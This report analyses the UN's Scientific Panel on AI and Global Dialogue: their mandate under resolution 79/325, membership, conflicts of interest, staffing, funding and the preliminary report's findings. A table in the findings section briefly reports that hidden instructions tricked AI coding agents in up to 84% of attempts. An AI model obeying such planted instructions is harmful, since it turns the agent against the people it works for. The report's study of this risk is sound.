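# The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI as Possible Standing Institutions

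## The three bodies and what review and consultation mean

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two bodies for artificial intelligence (AI): a panel of scientists and a yearly meeting of governments. Outside the UN, a smaller group of governments had formed a network of their AI testing institutes in 2024. None of the three bodies can inspect a company, rule on a complaint or order a state to do anything, but some diplomats and researchers hope they will become stronger institutions.

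The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 members, whom the UN General Assembly appoints for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, established the Panel and defines its work as "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel issues one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so the scientists may set out what is known about a danger but not tell governments which law to pass. The Panel may also issue thematic briefs, short papers on a single subject.

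The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups for up to two days a year, alongside a larger UN event. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, pick the main topics and, after the meeting, write the Co-Chairs' summary, which states do not negotiate.

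The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is outside the UN. Its members are safety institutes, meaning government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. It grew out of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and took its present name in December 2025. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) listed the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Kenya and the EU as participants. The institutes work together on how to test models. Resolution 79/325, including its limits, does not apply to them.

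### From the Advisory Body to resolution 79/325

The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI go back to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened for twelve months from October 2023. By the UN's count, it had 39 members from 33 countries, drawn from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), started from the unequal membership of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD. Seven countries, all of them rich, took part in every initiative, while 118 countries took part in none.

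The Advisory Body had earlier ranked seven functions an international AI institution might perform by how "hard" they were. Horizon scanning and building scientific consensus were among the softest, while reporting and peer review ranked sixth, and compliance and accountability ranked hardest. According to the feedback it gathered, harder functions such as monitoring, verification and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, and nobody had yet made the case. Member states also showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. So the experts proposed seven lighter measures rather than an agency, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to serve both.

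States took up the first two in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation which they adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. They agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue and to hold the Dialogue alongside other conferences, but they settled little else. They left the terms to negotiations under two co-facilitators, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

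Those negotiations ran from January to July 2025. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* timeline, the co-facilitators issued a first full draft on 19 March and then four revisions, the last on 17 July. Global Partners Digital, an advocacy group, reported in June in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, could not support the second revision and wanted more help for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies and laws. Global Partners Digital was itself unhappy that the second revision dropped the first revision's independent committee to help choose the Panel's members.

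The General Assembly adopted the result by consensus, meaning that no state objected strongly enough to ask for a vote. At the same meeting, the United States did ask for a vote on an unrelated text, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' press account, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports that Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, stressed that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but that this did not mean it had given up its priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as proof that the UN still mattered on fast-moving technology.

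| | Advisory Body, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's main report | Annual | Annual, "non‑prescriptive" |
| Other Panel papers | Quarterly digests on AI and the UN's development goals; ad hoc reports on new risks and gaps in governance | Thematic briefs, when the Panel thinks them necessary |
| Panel's life | Three to five years at first; extension subject to review by the Secretary-General | Members' term of three years; the General Assembly may decide on continuation |
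| Dialogue | Twice a year, with one meeting weighted towards risks | Once a year, up to two days |
| AI incidents | States share serious ones voluntarily | No mention |
| Staff | A new AI office reporting to the Secretary-General | Support "within existing resources and mandates" |

Not every change in the table is a serious loss. The quarterly digests were to cover useful applications of AI, and the power to write thematic briefs lets the Panel take up new risks as it sees them. Some provisions grew stronger during the negotiations. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the final text requires it, and the Panel's exchanges with the General Assembly increased from one a year to up to two.

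The Advisory Body also wanted governments to tell each other about AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded what their own agencies could handle, but the resolution left this out. The Advisory Body compared such sharing with how states reassure one another about nuclear safety through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and with disease surveillance at the World Health Organization. Sharing would have been voluntary, and a minister can still describe an incident at the Dialogue, since the resolution invites participants to share "lessons learned". But without a regular agenda item, nobody expects such a report, and a government that stays silent faces no consequences.

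The commitment to an agreed text weakened too. The third revision provided for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which states would adopt before the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact (the 2027 review). The fourth replaced this with a negotiated declaration. In the adopted version, the Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", and the outcome is an input to the review. States could still make those common understandings substantive. Not all critics of the process regretted the change. Global Partners Digital wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated only by governments, because it feared that stakeholders would lose their place.

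### What the military exclusion rules out

The Compact already covered only the "non-military domain". It was unclear at first how far this limit applied to the new bodies, but the public drafts show that states settled the question within six weeks.

The second revision of the UN General Assembly's draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dated 4 June 2025, mentioned the limit to non-military AI only in passing, as a description of the Compact. Readers could have taken this to mean that the limit did not apply to the Panel and the Dialogue. The third revision, of 24 June, stated that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes, but it did not mention what the two bodies would do under the resolution. The fourth revision, of 17 July, added "the activities of the Panel and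 the Dialogue" to the things the limit covers. The final text kept this wording almost unchanged.

So the Panel cannot devote a brief to autonomous weapons or target-selection software, and a state cannot use the Dialogue to ask another about AI in its nuclear command system. Many governments are interested in these matters. The Advisory Body counted 120 states in favour of a new treaty on autonomous weapons and urged governments to develop common understandings on how to test military AI. But it too wanted the proposed UN office to focus on civilian uses, so excluding military AI departed less from its advice than the other changes did.

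General-purpose models make the boundary hard to draw. A company might sell the same model to hospitals and to a defence ministry. The resolution's phrase "for military purposes" suggests that the boundary depends on how AI is used, not on the technology itself. On that reading, the Panel may assess how well the model finds flaws in software, even though an army could use the same ability. A government that would rather avoid the subject can argue the opposite, and the resolution does not define "military" or "non-military" or say who would settle the disagreement. Global Partners Digital had warned, based on the milder second revision, that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, and the later wording gives more reason for that concern.

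### Review, consultation and standing

A review function is the regular examination of whether states or developers keep the commitments they have made. A report that AI models have become better at writing malicious code is an assessment of the technology, while a report that a company released such a model without the tests it had promised is a review of the company. The UN already reviews states on human rights through the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's records every few years and the government under review responds to the others' recommendations. Global Partners Digital complained that the draft terms had no link to that process.

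A consultative function is a channel through which one state can raise a concern with another. Unlike a speech at a conference, it carries an expectation of an answer. The classic case is the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials took up questions about each other's compliance with arms control agreements. Consultation can be private, and it need not end in a finding of wrongdoing.

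A standing body continues from year to year without a new decision to renew it. How long a body lasts does not determine whether it only publishes or examines conduct closely.

Five tests show how close a body comes to providing review or consultation: continuity, access to information, commitments to review against, a duty to reply, and the power to adjust rules.

Continuity is the simplest test. A state that asks an awkward question one year needs to know that the institution will still exist the next. The IAEA passes because it has its own statute and its members do not have to vote every few years on whether it should exist. The Advisory Body failed because its mandate ran for a year and it ended after delivering its report.

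Access to information means receiving material that is not already public. IAEA inspectors have it when they visit a nuclear site and compare what they find with what the government declared. A committee that reads only published papers and company announcements lacks it, however good its members are, and a developer is unlikely to have published anything it wants to hide. Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel existing research to work with and lets it consult outside experts informally, but does not require any company or state to provide information.

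A reviewer also needs commitments precise enough to tell whether a state has broken them. In the Global Digital Compact's chapter on the Internet, states commit to refrain from Internet shutdowns, and a reviewer can check whether a government cut off access on election day. In the chapter on AI, they undertake to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems. Nearly any government could claim to be doing that, and no reviewer could easily show otherwise.

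If an AI agent operating from one country disrupts hospitals in another, a body with a duty to reply would let the second government put a written question to the first, which would have sixty days to respond. A body fails this test if a delegate can raise the matter in a plenary session and the next speaker can ignore it and read a prepared statement on digital divides. The closest provision in resolution 79/325 is the exchange between the General Assembly and the Panel's Co-Chairs. According to a United Nations transcript, Annalena Baerbock opened one such meeting as president of the Assembly. Governments can question scientists at these meetings, but they have no procedure for questioning each other.

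The power to adjust rules includes both changing them and agreeing on how to interpret them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, has this power. It extended its recommendations to terrorist financing when that became the pressing problem, without needing a treaty. A body that produces only a chairperson's summary lacks this power, because no state has accepted the summary's contents. The common understandings due in 2027 would fall somewhere between the two, because they would be agreed text that the Dialogue has no stated power to revise later.

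Review and consultation depend on the tests to different degrees. A reviewer needs commitments and information to begin, but can work without replies if the evidence is good enough. Two governments trying to clear up an alarming incident need replies but not detailed commitments. The General Assembly faces the same obstacle with both, because its resolutions are only recommendations outside the UN's own budget and internal affairs. It can create a panel and instruct the Secretary-General to support it, but it cannot by itself compel a government to disclose a test result or answer a letter.

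### Two expectations

The hopeful view is that modest forums grow into stronger institutions. The Advisory Body recalled how limits on chemical weapons developed from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has inspectors. It thought that the scientific panel could also evolve as needs changed, and that regular talks would build relationships and lines of communication for times of crisis. It suggested that a stronger institution might be justified if there were AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". Mishra and Manger, writing in a personal capacity, saw promise in the resolution's explicit mandates, timelines and outputs, which they argued are unusual in agreements that states water down to reach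 consensus. One of the two handles UN AI governance at the German foreign ministry.

Sceptics expect the bodies to remain talking shops. The effort to ban chemical weapons took 94 years, and armies used poison gas on a huge scale during that time. Mishra and Manger themselves called the wait until 2026 for a first Dialogue "an eternity in AI timelines", and warned that without money and political will the resolution would end as one more well-meant declaration. In the negotiations, states removed the incident channel and the binding-sounding outcome texts while the stakes were still low, and they seem unlikely to accept more once a review might embarrass them. Global Partners Digital feared that weak mechanisms would be worse than futile, because they would lend legitimacy to AI governance without real participation or accountability.

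The Financial Action Task Force is probably the better precedent for the optimists. It had no treaty behind it, yet its peer reviews damage the reputation of states that fall short. That is in tension with feedback the Advisory Body passed on, which held that treaty obligations must come before monitoring. But the Task Force started as a small group with one well-defined problem, while the Dialogue is open to every government and covers seven broad themes.

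The UN bodies could change in some ways through practice alone, without new permission. A government could already report an AI incident at the Dialogue, and the Co-Chairs could note in their summary which questions went unanswered. In a thematic brief, the Panel could compare a developer's published promises with the evidence, although a state that disliked this might object that the Panel had become prescriptive. A duty to reply, or a right to see unpublished test results, would require governments to bind themselves, and the earliest obvious occasion for that is the 2027 review.

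## Who sits on the Panel, who staffs it and who pays

If the Panel ever examines how states or companies behave, both will ask who chose its members and who pays for their work. The UN filled the 40 seats by open competition. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants had until 31 October 2025 to submit a form in English. The call covered technical AI research, applied work in fields such as health and farming, and related subjects such as law, ethics and risk assessment. Members are unpaid. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 applications, about 65 per seat, came in from more than 140 countries in about five weeks.

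Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Guterres sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names on 4 February 2026. The Assembly appointed all of them, over an objection from the United States, for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

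One American complaint, reported by the Inquirer, was about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had picked the members. The complaint has some merit, because although the UN published its criteria and a short biography of every member, its account of the process left out how reviewers scored applications and why Guterres preferred one qualified candidate to another. The three bodies that reviewed the applications also went on to staff the Panel's secretariat, so the UN effectively screened the scientists who are supposed to be independent of it.

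Resolution 79/325 bars UN employees from the Panel and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. During the negotiations, the UN General Assembly's third draft of the resolution capped nationality. The fourth, three weeks later, capped affiliation instead, which would have allowed any number of Americans or Chinese as long as they worked in different places.

China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. Nineteen members are women. The cap on members per country goes by nationality, and some members work abroad. Going by the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, at least seven members work in the United States, and the members from Iran, Senegal, Nigeria, Egypt and Saint Kitts and Nevis all hold posts at universities in North America or Switzerland. Princeton and ETH Zurich have each reached the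 limit of two members per institution. This does not make the Panel unrepresentative, since a Nigerian professor in Canada may know Nigeria well, and other members work in Kampala, Pretoria and Chennai. But it has fewer people with daily experience of how AI works in poorer countries than the list of nationalities suggests.

The members elected two Co-Chairs at their first meeting on 3 March 2026. The resolution requires one to be from a developed country and the other from a developing country. Yoshua Bengio of Canada is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, founded the research institute Mila and is Co-President of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. Maria Ressa of the Philippines is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution also allows up to three Vice-Chairs, but the UN's list of members does not name any.

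All 40 Panel members' terms end on the same day because Resolution 79/325 does not stagger them. The resolution also does not specify whether members may serve again or who fills a vacant seat. Unless the General Assembly acts before February 2029, the Panel could lose all its experienced members at once.

### The dispute over government guidance

Governments broadly agreed that the Panel should be independent of technology companies, but disagreed about whether it should also be independent of governments. Tony Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 countries. He says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer states "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

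Oweke bases the case for the link on two older bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. In both, scientists assess the evidence, while governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. A plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure. Governments that have helped with an assessment are more likely to use it, and a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it. Developing countries had a further reason, which Ressa gave when she and Bengio briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated record, she told delegates that the Global South understands best what it means to depend on systems it did not build and cannot inspect.

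Oweke concedes, however, that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and that its assessments take six or seven years. An AI assessment that took that long would describe models no longer in use. A government link would also give the states with the most AI companies a way to delay or soften findings about them.

The link might have worked in other ways. Under the first revision, the independent committee for choosing members would have had 20 seats, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. States would have nominated ten people and elected them in a plenary on AI, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford submission, proposed an advisory council of 40 member states beside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. States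 adopted neither. The fourth revision deleted the instruction to give weight to candidates whom governments put forward. The final text restored it, so the developing countries got part of what they wanted on nominations and nothing on guidance.

This outcome would give a review function a freedom that the IPCC's authors lack, because no government can strike out a finding or veto a subject. But no government has accepted any part in the Panel's work, so a state that disliked a finding about its own conduct could call it the opinion of 40 private individuals.

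### Rules the Panel made for itself

Resolution 79/325 does not specify how members should make decisions, handle conflicts of interest or settle disagreements. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text out of expediency. That left the members to write their own rules. Guterres told them at their first meeting that they had "a few months" to establish working methods, choose priorities and deliver an assessment, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

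Bengio gave the General Assembly the fullest public description of how the Panel organizes its work. The whole Panel chose seven themes and formed a working group on each: the science of AI, its uses in fields such as health and farming, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and management and governance. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. In each, a volunteer facilitator keeps the schedule and reports to a weekly meeting of the full Panel, but has no extra say over content. Any member may read another group's drafts and sit in on its meetings.

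Members met in Madrid for three days in April 2026, their only in-person meeting before the first report, and added a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. The group meets weekly and takes urgent editorial decisions, and any member may attend. This arrangement is similar to what diplomats and experts advised at a meeting in New York that February. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports their advice that effective scientific panels rely on a small core writing team, and that the new Panel needed clear rules on authorship, review and who makes decisions.

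The Panel appears to have found its core team before it settled its rules. Bengio's account covers how members divide the work, but not what happens when they cannot agree or when one of them has a stake in the subject. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, looked for such provisions in the preliminary report and the Panel's organisational documents. They found no account of how members determine content without consensus, and asked the Panel to publish its method, summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert comments. Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea.

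Under the EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), by contrast, the panel that helps the EU apply its AI Act adopts rules of procedure by simple majority, in agreement with its secretariat. Those rules must cover voting and the panel's principles of conduct, and the experts must review them at least every two years. The UN Panel could adopt something similar now without asking the General Assembly. Early improvisation was probably unavoidable, since the members had four months to write a report with colleagues they had mostly never met. It will be harder to defend in the Panel's second year, especially if a company or government contests a finding and asks which procedure produced it.

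### Members who work for technology companies

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare work at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the business software company Salesforce. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Several others have commercial ties elsewhere, including Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud before he became director of Zhejiang Lab in China.

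Ties to governments can raise the same doubts. Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly voted on the list, citing "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, according to the United Nations meeting record. Its delegate pointed to the expert's links with Russian institutions and his role at a leading state-owned bank. Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian on the Panel, is responsible for "human-centric AI" at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Yutaka Matsuo, the Japanese member, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

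Resolution 79/325 requires every Panel member to disclose financial, professional and personal interests throughout their term. Members also serve as UN "experts on mission", a legal status with its own rules of conduct. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), each has promised not to take instructions on Panel work from any government "or other source". An employer would count as another source, so Meta's research director must not take instructions from the company on what to write for the Panel.

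The promise does not address a more ordinary problem, that employees know without being told which findings would hurt their company, and may own shares in it. Disclosure helps only if someone can act on it, and the Panel has not published its members' declarations or any rule on when a member must stay out of a discussion. In June, the EU's delegate asked the Co-Chairs how they managed conflicts of interest in practice and how they kept members' employers out of internal deliberations. The Group of 77 and China also asked how the Panel would avoid such conflicts, so governments evidently did not think the resolution had settled the matter.

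Other scientific bodies handle this in different ways, as Tucker and colleagues describe. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. At the IPCC, a standing committee reviews the declarations, which remain confidential. The EU (2025) went further when it set up its AI Act panel, saying that experts should be independent from any provider of AI systems or models, a standard that would exclude the four company employees.

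There is still a good case for having them. Companies train almost all leading models, so their researchers know how training and testing work and which published results to doubt. The Panel cannot demand unpublished information from a developer, but a member who has worked inside one can at least tell the others what to look for. Their jobs also differ. A lab in Nairobi that builds tools with charities has less to lose from a warning about frontier models than a team that sells them. Removing the four would not end the industry's influence either. Oweke notes that companies fund much of AI research, which affects professors as well, and Tucker and colleagues found that the preliminary report's claims about AI capabilities relied heavily on evidence from developers.

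Four members out of 40 cannot outvote the rest, but they could have more influence in a body that works by broad consensus. Ressa told the General Assembly that agreement among 40 people moves a text towards the centre, and that governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A few reluctant members could weaken the text further, although Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of capture.

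The objection is weaker while the Panel only summarises research. Savarese's knowledge of AI agents is useful for an overview of them, and a published declaration of his interests would let readers allow for them. If the Panel examined whether Salesforce or one of its competitors had kept a safety commitment, he would have to withdraw, and the Panel would need a committee with the authority to make him. The EU's stricter rule suits a panel that supports the enforcement of a law. The UN Panel would need a similar rule before it could credibly judge companies' conduct.

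### The secretariat

The Panel's members have other jobs, so they rely heavily on their support staff. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Under-Secretary-General who heads ODET, coordinates the secretariat. The UN describes the secretariat's role as "enabling", meaning that it handles logistics and gives substantive help when members ask. It does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

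The preliminary report names 21 people.

| UN body | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| ODET | 9 | Coordination, fundraising and logistics, communications |
| United Nations University | 3 | Editing and drafting |
| UNESCO | 3 | Rapporteurs |
| ITU | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN human rights office | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN Industrial Development Organization | 1 | Rapporteur |
| Department of Peace Operations | 1 | Rapporteur |

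The list does not show how much time each person spends on the Panel. Most of the agencies' staff, such as a rapporteur on loan from UNESCO, presumably still have duties at their own agencies. Only three of the 21 edit and draft, and another three handle communications.

ODET dominates the secretariat more than governments intended. Oweke explains that UN bodies with overlapping digital mandates compete for shrinking donations, and some lobby governments to enlarge their own role at another body's expense. States therefore did not want ODET to run the secretariat alone, and their resolution asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including a working group of UN bodies active in AI. Several agencies take part, but ODET supplies the coordinator and by far the most people. Tucker and colleagues object that ODET has its own policy mandate and want a firewall between it and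 the scientists.

The three drafters from the United Nations University are already partly independent of it, because they report to the Panel on the substance of the text and to the university only on administrative matters. Members also bring their own helpers. Bengio's institute, Mila, says that several people from its community contributed to the preliminary report. An unpaid panel with three drafters needs that kind of help, but it favours members whose institutions can spare researchers, which less wealthy universities may be unable to do.

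### Money

The instruction to support the Panel "within existing resources" means that states added no money for the work, so Guterres had to use existing staff or look for donors. He had few reserves. When he presented the 40 names in February 2026, a South African journalist reminded him that the UN was talking about running out of cash in July, the month of the first Dialogue. "As you and I both know, there are no resources," the journalist said, according to the UN transcript. Guterres replied that he was sure he would find funds for a purpose of global interest, and that states would pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules. When pressed on whether the United States would pay, he said only that "obligations are obligations".

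The resolution also allows voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and others, as long as the sums or gifts are made public "in the interest of full transparency". The preliminary report credits the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body that grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder, with making the Panel's work possible. Neither the Panel nor the UN has yet published a budget, the amount any donor gave, or a breakdown between cash and help in kind. Spain's contribution probably included hosting the Madrid meeting, since it had offered to host the first in-person gathering, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

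Readers cannot judge a donor's influence from its name alone. Someone reading a finding about German industry would want to know if Germany had paid most of the Panel's costs, but would care much less if it had paid for a few plane tickets. Tucker and colleagues want the amounts and conditions published, and they want contributions pooled so that no government's money pays for a particular report. (Tech Policy Press, which published their critique, has itself received grants from the Omidyar Network and disclosed this beneath the article.) Publishing the sums would be easy, cost almost nothing and fit the wording of the resolution.

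### What a panel of this size can do

The members and staff have shown they can produce a yearly synthesis. They delivered the preliminary report within four months of the first meeting, after more than 60 virtual meetings. In the spring, most members attended two or three a week without pay. Bengio called the Madrid meeting vital and asked governments to fund more like it. The first full annual report is due in 2027, and the longer timetable should make the work easier, provided that members with full-time jobs are willing to keep up a similar pace until 2029.

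Thematic briefs would be harder to staff. The EU alone suggested nine subjects in June, including cybersecurity, children, labour markets and malicious use by non-state actors. Three drafters could not produce nine briefs a year as well as an annual report unless members or their institutions wrote most of the text. A few briefs a year look feasible, including one written quickly after a serious event, if enough members set aside other work.

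The UN also describes the Panel as an "early-warning system", but its present staff cannot deliver that. Early warning requires someone to follow new models, test results and incidents every week, keep comparable records over time, and notice when a company quietly changes its safety policy. Volunteers who meet for an hour or two cannot do this reliably, and nobody on the published staff list has this job. Regular reviews of developers or states would need similar staffing, including someone to write to them, follow up and check their answers. Even a small permanent team of analysts would help more than another 40 experts, but it would need funding that does not depend on each year's donors, which the General Assembly has not provided.

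## How the Panel writes its annual report

The Panel only summarises existing research, so its members run no experiments and test no AI models. They read what others have published, judge how far to trust it, and write a yearly summary that a minister's staff can follow. The summary is meant to be "policy-relevant", and Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the members had selected what matters for coming policy decisions from the scientific literature. It is also meant to be "non-prescriptive", so it does not tell governments which policies to adopt.

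States disagreed on how far the report should go in recommending policy. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would offer "concrete and actionable recommendations". India, which belongs to that group, told the Panel to avoid "policy prescription". Bengio agreed with India, saying that a panel that made recommendations would soon become politicised and that countries should bring their preferences and values to the Dialogue.

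The published text still contains some advice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. It also calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers and governments. Many readers will agree with these mild suggestions, but a government that wants to discredit the report for other reasons could quote them as proof that the scientists exceeded their mandate.

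### From the first meeting to the preliminary report

Guterres told the members at their first meeting, held online, that their report would set the standard for what followed, according to the United Nations. In April, UN News (2026) could still only give examples of topics the report might cover. Ressa later said that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half, with figures through May. They published it on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva.

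By Ressa's account, nationality caused less trouble than either Co-Chair had feared. She told the General Assembly that members from different countries agreed easily on most issues, and that the debate was over risks versus opportunities, with members from developing countries pressing for more attention to the opportunities.

In its FAQ, the United Nations had announced the July document as the Panel's "inaugural annual report", but the Panel's members called it preliminary because they had too little time to make it comprehensive. The first full edition will inform the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

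No outside experts formally reviewed the draft, although Bengio said in June that the Panel might set up a mechanism for consulting them. The UN does not review the findings either. The 40 members, with their helpers, therefore wrote the text, checked it and approved it, and some slips got through:

- The main text says that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, but a figure caption turns this into close to 75% of *global* AI computing capacity.
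- The members describe a jump in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser, from between 20 and 30 to 423, as a 1,000% surge. It is at least 1,300%.
- One passage says that women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography. Another says that some 99% of *all* deepfake videos target girls and women.

None of these mistakes undermines the report's main warnings. But an outside reviewer with a week to read the draft would probably have caught them, and a hostile government or company will look for mistakes of this kind.

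Bengio's prepared account left out disagreement among members, but the EU asked about it. He said that in Madrid the members had considered what would happen if one of them objected to a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse, and that the report would state any refusal at the end, so that one member could not veto the majority's view. Nobody refused to sign off.

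This procedure covers only objections serious enough to make someone reject the document. A member who accepts the report but doubts its paragraph on losing control of AI has nowhere to record that doubt. The disclaimer says that the report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. But at the launch Ressa called the report the minimum that all the members agree on, whereas Bengio had told the General Assembly that the text sometimes covered what "a sufficient majority" agreed on. Readers cannot tell from the text whether all 40 members accept a finding or only, say, 25.

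The preliminary report has no graded scale for how likely or well supported its findings are. The Panel could adopt terms like those used by the IPCC, the climate panel. In IPCC reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "high confidence" reflects both the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

### Findings in the seven domains

Each of the seven working groups contributed a chapter with a main conclusion and a list of key points.

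| Domain | Main finding | An example from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI science | Capabilities are rising faster than researchers' ability to measure them | The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education, farming | AI built for one task helps where local services can use it | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease |
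| Economy | Gains are not automatic, and who will receive them is unclear | Forecasts of AI's effect on output differ by a factor of ten |
| Security and environment | AI helps attackers and defenders, and is itself a target | Hidden instructions tricked AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights and democracy | How persuasive AI is depends on how developers build it | Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive |
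| Culture and child safety | AI serves few of the world's languages well, and children face new abuse | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes |
| Management and governance | Governance tools are fragmented, and few measure their own effect | Over 40 types of instrument exist |

The education chapter describes one of the clearest experiments, in which researchers in Türkiye gave nearly a thousand secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, and students with a tutor that gave hints instead of answers did 127% better. When the researchers then tested what the students had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the hints reduced the damage. The finding is useful to an education ministry because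 the design made such a difference.

On the economy, the members report that researchers disagree. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs that AI affects fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, but Danish studies found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Cautious forecasts have AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output grows roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The members do not choose among these findings and forecasts, and they list productivity and jobs among the areas where researchers cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

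The security chapter relies more on companies' accounts. Its main example is Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic, which found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws, the newest models succeeded 83.1% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the best model a year earlier. The members note that the same skill lets defenders patch flaws and attackers exploit them, and that the developers themselves decided who could use the most capable versions.

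According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of linked chips) in 2025. China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese ones 35, and all others 13. Companies produced 91% of these models. The supply chain is even more concentrated. ASML dominates the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC their manufacture, and Nvidia their design.

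These figures show where known clusters are, not who owns or rents them, so a European company that rents American machines does not appear in Europe's share. They are still strong evidence that most countries cannot train a leading model alone. The members also warn that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. This future risk is plausible, but the cluster figures do not measure it.

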